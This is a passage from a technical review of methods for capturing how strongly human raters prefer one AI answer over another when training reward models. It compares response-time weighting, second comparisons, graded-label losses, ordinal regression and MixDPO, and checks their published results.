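ResponseRank requires a record of which choices came from the same rater. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works with anonymous raters, even if each makes only one choice. It estimates the average strength of preference across all raters, which is needed for the utilitarian sum.

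The method counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the time taken. With a threshold of 1, the weight is 3 for a choice made in 0.25 units of time, 1 at 0.5 units and 0.16 at 1 unit. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average of these weighted choices approaches the true average strength as the number of raters grows, however much the raters disagree.

In the earlier example, eighty raters prefer A by 1 point and twenty prefer B by 10. Raters choose A in 58% of comparisons, so binary labels favor A. Under the drift-diffusion model, the eighty take 0.92 units of time on average and the twenty take 0.2. The method gives more weight to the minority's quick choices, and with enough raters it recovers B's true lead of 1.2 points per rater. In theory, this removes the loss that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable when only choices are recorded.

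The developer also has to know the threshold. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest choices in the data, because a tally takes longer to reach a higher threshold, which makes very quick choices rarer. Their proof assumes that all raters have the same threshold. If some raters are more cautious than others, the method estimates the threshold of the least cautious, and the average strength will be wrong. A developer who knows which raters are, for example, experts and which are crowdworkers can estimate a threshold for each group.

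Reading time is a more serious obstacle. Echenique and colleagues can correct for it if it adds the same amount of time to every choice, but they leave varying reading times to future work. Reading times for AI answers vary widely, and reading two long answers probably takes much longer than deciding between them. Echenique and colleagues suggest treating length as one more feature of the answers. In their model, however, a feature shifts the rater's preference toward one answer, whereas extra length presumably slows the choice whichever answer the rater prefers.

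The tests used simulated raters and 98 real people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. For the real choices, the target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, while Bradley–Terry leveled off at about 0.993 or 0.994. The improvement is small, and the problem was easy because it had only two features, the amount of money and the delay. The options also took seconds to read, so we can't infer much from this result about how the method would work on pages of text.

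### Asking which preference is stronger

A rater who can't put a number on a preference may still be able to say that it is stronger than another. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose adding a second comparison. After choosing the better answer to each of two prompts, a rater would say which pair of answers differed more. Almost anyone would say that the "#NAME?" pair differs more than the nuclear family pair.

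The method assumes that the stronger preference should have the larger reward gap. Training uses the current gap of the weaker preference as a target for the stronger one:

loss = −log P, where P = 1 / (1 + e^−(stronger gap − weaker gap))

Suppose the stronger preference has a gap of 1.5 and the weaker one a gap of 1. Ordinary DPO would push the stronger gap up with a force of 0.18, while this loss pushes it up with a force of 0.38. The weaker gap stays fixed during the step because training could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also cap the target at 10 to keep training stable.

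Second comparisons only rank preferences by strength, so a few of them aren't enough to settle a trade-off. The two developers in the earlier medical example would both call the medical improvement the largest, yet they prefer different models. Many second comparisons can show how much larger one improvement is than another if they include the right pairs. If a rater finds the step from C to B as large as the step from B to A, the step from C to A must be twice as large as either, and a chain of such equal steps can measure larger differences. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, complete information of this kind determines utilities up to their unit and zero point.

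Chittepu and colleagues made 120,000 second comparisons from the AI-generated scores in UltraFeedback, about two for each pair of answers, instead of collecting them from people. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and used another reward model to judge the results. The new method, using randomly chosen second comparisons, beat plain DPO on 62.4% of prompts. A version of DPO that used the exact score differences as margins beat plain DPO on 61.3%. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the score differences was about as useful as their exact sizes.

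They then had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, make the second comparisons for 5,000 pairs. An AI judge preferred the answers of the model trained with these comparisons to plain DPO's on 65% of prompts, compared with 58% for the model trained with exact score differences. But the model trained with second comparisons was no better than plain DPO at picking the better of two answers written by others, with an accuracy of 63% for both.

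Which preferences were compared also affected the results. When preferences are paired at random, strong ones win more of the comparisons, so training concentrates on them. Chittepu and colleagues also tried matching every preference with two weaker ones, which gives weak preferences equal attention. Accuracy at picking the better answer rose from about 71% to 80%, but the win rate against plain DPO fell from 62.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the drop to the model learning weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. This supports Whitfill and Slocum's objection to counting every pair equally, since the model that predicted more choices correctly wrote worse answers.

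These experiments didn't test whether people can reliably compare the strength of two preferences. Chittepu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which raters gave more consistent results when they picked the best and worst of several items than when they scored each one. Comparing the strength of two preferences is harder, because raters must keep four answers in mind, often on unrelated subjects.

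### Cost, comparability and gaming

| Method | Extra work for the rater | What comparing raters requires | Easiest way to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Typing a number | Money is worth the same to everyone | Name a higher price |
| Response time | None | Everyone has the same threshold and noise | Choose faster |
| Second comparison | Weighing two pairs against each other | A separate scale for each rater's answers | Always call the favored preference stronger |

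Recording response time adds almost no work, but only if the interface times the choice separately from everything else a rater does. Prices add little time, but second comparisons could add a lot of work. If raters had to reread both pairs each time, two second comparisons per pair would mean reading eight answers on top of the original two. A developer could reduce this to one extra click by showing two prompts together and asking about strength right after the rater has judged both.

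Only the method of Echenique and colleagues is meant to measure whether one rater cares more than another, and it relies on assumption to do so. The drift-diffusion model measures strength relative to the noise in a person's thinking, so someone who decides with half the usual noise would look like someone with stronger preferences. Prices are affected by raters' wealth. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation removes most of this effect, but it also removes real differences in how strongly raters care. Second comparisons and ResponseRank's rankings don't compare strength between raters, but developers don't need that comparison if they only want one person's trade-offs across prompts.

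Hypothetical prices are the easiest to inflate because a rater can type any number without having to pay it. Dividing each price by the standard deviation of that rater's prices limits the effect of inflation. If a rater multiplies every price by ten, the results stay the same. If a rater prices 99 pairs at 1 and the last at 1,000, the 99 pairs each end up at about 0.01 and the last at about 10.

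Response time is a useful measure of preference strength only while raters don't know they are being timed or don't care. Under the method for anonymous raters, a choice made in 0.05 units of time has a weight of 19, so someone who clicks without reading would count as having an extremely strong preference. Contractors paid by the task already have a reason to hurry. ResponseRank is less affected by hurrying, because rushing every choice equally doesn't change the order of the response times.

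A rater who answers a second comparison falsely can raise one of their preferences only by lowering another. Raters could still use this to concentrate their influence on the few questions they care about, much as they could with a fixed budget of credits. They could not increase their influence on every question at once, as long as the developer gives each rater the same number of comparisons.

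## Reward models trained on graded labels

Developers mostly record preference strength as grades such as "slightly better" or "much better". To train on these grades, they have to change the Bradley–Terry loss, and researchers have tried four main ways to do so.

### Four ways to use a grade

Below, "gap" means the reward gap in favor of the answer the rater chose, and P(x) is the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^−x). The plain loss is −log P(gap). Suppose a half-trained reward model gives both the "#NAME?" pair and the nuclear family pair a gap of 1. The plain loss is then 0.31 for each, even if a rater graded the first pair "much better" and the second "slightly better".

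For *Llama 2*, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap, with larger margins for stronger grades:

loss = −log P(gap − margin)

With a margin of 3, the loss on the "#NAME?" pair rises to −log P(−2), or 2.13. A gap of 1 in the right direction now gives the same loss as a gap of 2 in the wrong direction would without the margin.

Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by a weight instead:

loss = −weight × log P(gap)

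A weight of 3 gives 3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.94. They point out that this is much like showing the reward model the same pair three times.

A soft label replaces the certainty that the chosen answer is better with a probability, p:

loss = −p × log P(gap) − (1 − p) × log P(−gap)

If p is 0.95 for the top grade, the loss is 0.95 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 1.31 = 0.36. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trace this approach to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values of p for four grades.

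In all three methods, someone has to choose the margins, weights or probabilities by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning them through ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model learns its scores together with a set of thresholds that divide the possible gaps into bands, one for each grade. Suppose the thresholds settle at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with the same numbers below zero for the other answer. A gap of 1 then lies in the band for "slightly better". Raters vary, so every grade still has some chance:

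probability of a grade = P(upper threshold − gap) − P(lower threshold − gap)

At a gap of 1, the formula gives probabilities of 12% for "much better", 26% for "better", 24% for "slightly better", 20% for "about equal" and 18% for the grades that favor the other answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater gave. For "much better", the loss is 2.13, the same as with a margin of 3, because the top grade has no upper threshold.

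The sizes of these losses aren't comparable between methods. What matters is how hard each label pushes the two scores apart. For the two pairs, both at a gap of 1:

| Method | "Much better": loss | "Much better": push | "Slightly better": loss | "Slightly better": push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
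| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Ordinal regression | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0 |

The methods also differ in whether they limit the gap between the two scores. With a soft label of 0.95, training moves the gap toward about 2.9, where P(gap) equals 0.95, and narrows any larger gap. With a soft label of 0.75, the target is 1.1. Margins and weights set no upper limit, so training keeps widening the gap, but more weakly as it grows. Ordinal regression sets a target for every grade except the top one. With these thresholds, a "slightly better" label moves the gap toward 1, the middle of its band.

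Weights and margins also differ in their effects when raters disagree. Suppose raters split 62 to 38 on some kind of pair, and everyone on both sides says "much better". Under the plain loss, the gap between the two scores settles at about 0.5. A weight of 3 leaves it there, because it triples the effect of both sides' labels. A margin of 3 moves it to about 2.6. So a margin changes how far apart the scores end up, while a weight mainly changes how much each pair influences training. The margin is closer to what a developer needs for trade-offs across prompts, but it overshoots on disputed pairs. Here, averaging the 100 grades, counting each "much better" as 3 points for the preferred response, would give a gap of only 0.72.

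### Margins and weights on human grades

Meta tested the margin on Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. It compared no margin with a small margin (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and a large one (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often the reward model scored the rater's preferred answer higher.

| Rater's grade | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
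| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large margin helped most on the pairs that raters felt most strongly about, adding 1.6 points, but did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs. The average gain was half a point at most, and Meta gave no uncertainty estimate for it.

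Meta also found that using a margin had the side effect of making the reward model's scores more extreme. The scores split into a high group and a low group, and the larger margin made the split sharper. Meta warned that the last stage of training can be sensitive to such changes. The split is also a problem for a method meant to teach degrees of difference, because two answers in the same group get similar scores even if one is clearly better.

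As the chat model improved, raters called far more pairs "negligibly better / unsure" and fewer "significantly better". The weakest grade has a margin of 0, which leaves the loss unchanged, so the margin had less effect on the loss as the project went on. This may be part of the reason Meta removed the margin from Llama 3, although *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions only the larger amount of data.

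Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with three losses: a plain loss, one with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and one with weights of 1, 2 and 3. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Its overall score averages four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

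| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| A reward model already trained on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss scored highest in both rows, beating the plain loss by 1.2 points in the first and 1.0 point in the second. Adding a margin made no difference in the first row and little in the second. The second row started from a reward model that already scored 93.0, and only the weighted loss improved on it.

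These gains vary by category. In the first row, the weighted version did 3.2 points better than the plain one on hard chat and 2.7 points better on safety, but 1.9 points worse on reasoning. The margin version gained 4.1 points on safety and lost 3.1 on reasoning. Because these changes are large and go in both directions, the overall result depends on how much weight a benchmark gives each category.

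Wang and colleagues trained the starting model by least squares to predict the raters' separate helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, without any comparisons, and it did about as well as the best model trained only on comparisons. They conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses everything the raters recorded. That seems right for HelpSteer2, where the same raters gave both kinds of label in one sitting.

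### Grades as predicted agreement

The probability in a soft label needs a definition. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, by Liu, Pan and colleagues, suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. The rater is then predicting how many people would agree. A rater who followed this instruction would give the top grade to an answer whose only improvement is one corrected misspelling, because almost everyone would prefer it, even if they cared little about the difference.

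Grades of this kind can make the data less noisy but can't add missing information about trade-offs. Liu and colleagues assume that the grades for a pair average out to the true share of people who prefer one answer to the other. They prove that graded and binary labels then have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data both would lead to the same reward model, but fewer graded labels are needed to learn it.

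Suppose 80% of people prefer an answer. A binary label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. If raters can also choose a tie, worth 0.5, the labels could be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. Both kinds of label average 0.8, but the variance is 0.16 for the binary labels and 0.06 for the three-level ones. A developer would need about 2.7 times as many binary labels to estimate that average equally well.

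Liu and colleagues tested this on an existing set of 80,000 preference pairs. A strong reward model estimated the share of people who would prefer each answer, and the researchers drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from those shares. They trained two small models on the same number of labels of each kind. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
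|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Going from two levels to three brought most of the improvement. But on new pairs from the original dataset, all four kinds of label gave accuracies within about half a point of one another.

These are the largest gains from grades in any of the controlled comparisons, but the grades were simulated rather than given by people. The researchers drew them in a way that satisfied the assumption of the proof. The grades also came from a reward model that was at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and finer labels pass on more of what that model had learned. Liu and colleagues connect their theory to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities. Human grades would need to predict other people's choices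 well to bring similar gains.

Their second experiment tested the effect of including ties, which many developers discard. They fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties instead of none, accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for the Llama model and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. On RewardBench, replacing 75% of the ordinary comparisons with ties raised Llama's score from 76.6% to 77.5% and lowered Gemma's from 83.2% to 82.4%. The replacement did little harm even though it left only 8,192 pairs with a winner. Reward models trained only on ties learned nothing useful.

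Ties had a much larger effect on the sizes of the reward gaps. The researchers measured how well the gaps matched the simulated shares, using the same logarithmic loss as in training. A reward model that gave every pair a gap of zero would have a loss of 0.69. Gemma's loss was 6.48 when it was trained without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. The version trained without ties picked the right answer in more than 93% of cases, so its accuracy alone would not have shown that its gaps were far too large.

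### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench, for 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Their main tables compare three versions of ordinal regression against three other methods, which use margins, weights and soft labels. All six methods use the grade, so the tables show which use of grades works best, but not whether grades are better than binary labels.

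The leading version has symmetric thresholds, so "much better" requires the same gap whichever answer it favors. Averaged over the 12 settings, this version is 2.0 percentage points ahead of margins, 1.8 ahead of weights and 4.3 ahead of soft labels. It beats all three older methods in seven of the settings, but not in the other five. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, for example, it scores 0.651 on RM-Bench and the margin method scores 0.657. Its average lead over the best older method in each setting is only about 0.2 points.

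Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, and another experiment in the paper suggests how much such runs vary. The researchers randomly moved some or all of the training grades up or down one level and retrained the Llama model. It scored 0.843 on RewardBench with the original grades, 0.808 with 75% of them moved, and 0.846 with all of them moved. More errors in the grades should not improve a reward model, so differences of 0.03 or 0.04 between methods may be due to chance.

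Afsharrad and colleagues see this experiment as evidence that learned thresholds absorb raters' mistakes in using the scale. But the shifts went up and down equally often, so there was no consistent bias to absorb. A simpler reading is that accuracy on RewardBench depends mostly on which answer the labels favor. A one-level shift can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it. When the researchers replaced half of the grades with random ones, which often reversed the preference, the score fell to 0.757.

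Their direct comparison with binary labels covers one case, Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench. The model trained with the plain loss misranked 433 pairs, and the one trained with ordinal regression misranked 282, or 35% fewer. The improvement is large but again comes from one run.

Part of it may come from extra data. The researchers report 8,677 training pairs for HelpSteer2, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 after leaving out pairs with an average grade of zero. The difference of about 1,900 matches the number of zero-grade pairs in the dataset. Ordinal regression can learn from these pairs that the gap should be small. The plain loss needs a winner, so it can't use them in the same way. Using ties is an advantage of grades, but it is different from knowing how strong the other preferences are.

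The paper also measures how much higher the reward model scored the worse answer when it made an error. The average gap was 3.83 with the plain loss and 0.50 with ordinal regression, a reduction of 87%. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that ordinal regression avoids confident mistakes, which could mislead the AI model in the last stage of training.

However, the two numbers are on different scales. Ordinal regression has no natural unit, because a larger scale fits correctly graded pairs better. In the earlier example, a gap of 1 gave "slightly better" a probability of 24%. Doubling the gap and all the thresholds raises that probability to 46%, even though the answers are the same. To stop this growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty for large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small. The plain loss had no such penalty. Dividing all the scores from the plain loss by 7.7 would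 bring their average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings.

The largest errors were about 20 for the plain loss and 2.5 for ordinal regression, roughly five times the average in both cases. Much of the reported 87% could therefore be a difference in units. A fairer test would divide each error by the typical score gap that the same reward model gives to pairs it ranks correctly. The correlation that Kaufmann and colleagues used in their simulations also avoids the problem, because multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change it. However, calculating it requires knowing the true preference strengths.

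Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how well the reward model predicted the grade itself. On validation data from HelpSteer3, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one level 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%, compared with 60.2% and 95.7% on the training data, so the model had partly memorized the grades.

For comparison, they froze reward models trained with margins, weights and soft labels, then fitted thresholds to them. These models predicted the exact grade in 11% to 16% of test cases and came within one level in 37% to 49%. If the test set has the same mix of grades as the whole dataset, always guessing "about equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The older methods did worse than this constant guess, so something probably went wrong in fitting their thresholds, and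 the comparison is weak evidence of what those reward models had learned. The ordinal model beat the constant guess by about 8 percentage points on exact grades and 17 within one level.

### Inferring strength without human grades

Some researchers try to get the benefits of preference-strength labels without asking raters for them. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, to avoid the cost of human grading, and reports better accuracy. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compares margins based on GPT-4's scores with one constant margin for every machine-generated pair. The two reward models reranked answers about equally well, but the one trained with a constant margin seemed more likely to reward the style and length of AI-written text.

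Developers can also use a model's confidence to choose which pairs to keep. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a language model with 125 million parameters labels preference pairs to train a model about ten times its size. The larger model's average accuracy was 65.7% when trained on human labels, 66.7% when trained on all of the small model's labels, and 70.0% when trained on only the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about. This resembles Meta's filter for Llama 3, which used raters' grades instead of a model's confidence.

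Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, work with ordinary binary labels. In DPO, the constant β multiplies every gap, so it determines how sharply the model expects raters to distinguish between answers. MixDPO assumes that β varies from label to label and learns how widely it varies:

loss = −log (average of P(β × gap) over the possible values of β)

Suppose β is 0.5 for half of the labels and 1.5 for the other half, instead of 1 for all of them. When a label contradicts the model by a gap of 4, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.98 under ordinary DPO and 0.46 under MixDPO. In effect, MixDPO treats such a label as the result of a weak preference.

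However, it learns one distribution for the whole dataset and does not identify which labels reflect strong preferences. Since it uses only binary labels, Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result applies to it too.

Imai and colleagues tested two shapes for the distribution. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and the table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model it started from. Community Alignment is a collection of preferences from several cultures about value-laden questions.

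| Data | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

The gamma version's headline gain is 11.2 points on PRISM, where raters have diverse values. On Anthropic's data it scored about 11 points lower than plain DPO, and almost 17 points lower with a Llama model. In a fuller set of results in the same paper, plain DPO scored 58.7% on PRISM and the gamma version scored 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points, or about half the headline figure. In that set, a log-normal version with a fixed distribution scored 63.5%, while one that learned its distribution scored 61.0% at the researchers' preferred setting. The benefit may therefore come from using a loss that penalizes surprising labels less, rather than from learning how much preference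 strength varies.

All of these methods can help with noisy data without new human labels. But margins from a reward model trained on binary labels add no information about which improvements matter more, and GPT-4's scores add only GPT-4's estimate of that.

### From the reward model to the final model

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better AI model, and few studies have checked whether it does. Wang and colleagues applied the plain, margin and weighted losses to DPO on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. The resulting language models nearly tied on Arena-Hard, scoring 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about 3 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test with an AI judge, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. They note that the weighted version performed best overall, but chance could easily explain differences this small.

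The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. The same language model reached 85.0 on Arena-Hard when trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that generates new answers and scores them with a reward model. That reward model was trained with the weighted loss, so grades did contribute to the paper's best model. With PPO, the more common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, the same reward model led to a score of only 58.6.

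Khorasani and colleagues report the most favorable result for a final model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human grades from HelpSteer3 with a modified version of DPO. With a reward model as judge, the resulting model beat one trained with plain DPO on 68% of one set of 400 prompts and 65% of another set of 800, counting ties as half. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, it won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo's answers, compared with 16.4% for plain DPO. Its answers were also shorter on average than plain DPO's, so extra length does not explain its higher win rates.

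The method combines three changes, and the grade is only one of them. It subtracts a margin for the grade, then divides the result by a number between 0.5 and 2 that depends on the prompt:

loss = −log P((gap − margin) / prompt scale)

When the gap is 1 and the margin is 3, the loss is 1.31 with a scale of 2 and 4.02 with a scale of 0.5. The scale changes how strongly training responds to a shortfall, but not the target gap. The third change divides each answer's implicit score by the answer's length. The win rates over plain DPO don't separate the margin's effect from those of the other two changes.

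Khorasani and colleagues intend the scale to reflect how uncertain people's judgments are on each prompt. They prove that a single comparison can't determine the scale, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of answers. They therefore learn it from features that prompts share, but acknowledge that it may also reflect errors unrelated to raters' uncertainty.

### More binary labels for the same money

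None of these studies compares graded labels with a larger set of binary labels that costs the same. For a single rater, a grade adds little cost. Even naming a price took Whitfill and Slocum's raters only 6% to 10% longer, and picking a grade should take less time than that. Leaving out grades would therefore pay for at most about a tenth more binary labels. If a three-level label were worth 2.7 binary ones, as in the example with an 80% split, grades would be well worth their extra cost. Human grades are much less reliable than simulated ones, but they would have to lose nearly all of that advantage before the extra binary labels were the better purchase.

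Paying several people to grade each pair reduces the number of pairs a developer can label on the same budget. NVIDIA used three to five raters per pair, so its 6,766 training pairs took at least 20,000 judgments. With one binary label per pair, the same effort would have covered at least three times as many pairs. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with the plain loss also learned from the averaged judgments of several raters. The 1.2-point gain therefore shows the benefit of using grades already collected, but not whether collecting them this way was the best use of the money.

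Grades probably also help less when a developer already has a lot of data. They raised accuracy by about a point with several thousand pairs at NVIDIA and by about half a point in Meta's much larger dataset. Meta also found that Llama 2's reward models were still improving as it added data. A developer with a million comparisons could reasonably do without a margin if the reward model only has to rank answers correctly.

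Nearly all of these comparisons measure ranking accuracy, which is also where binary labels should do best. To test whether grades capture trade-offs across prompts, a developer could train one reward model on graded labels and another on as many binary labels as the same money would buy. Raters would then choose between pairs of AI models, each better than the other on some prompts, and the developer would check which reward model's total scores predict those choices more often.
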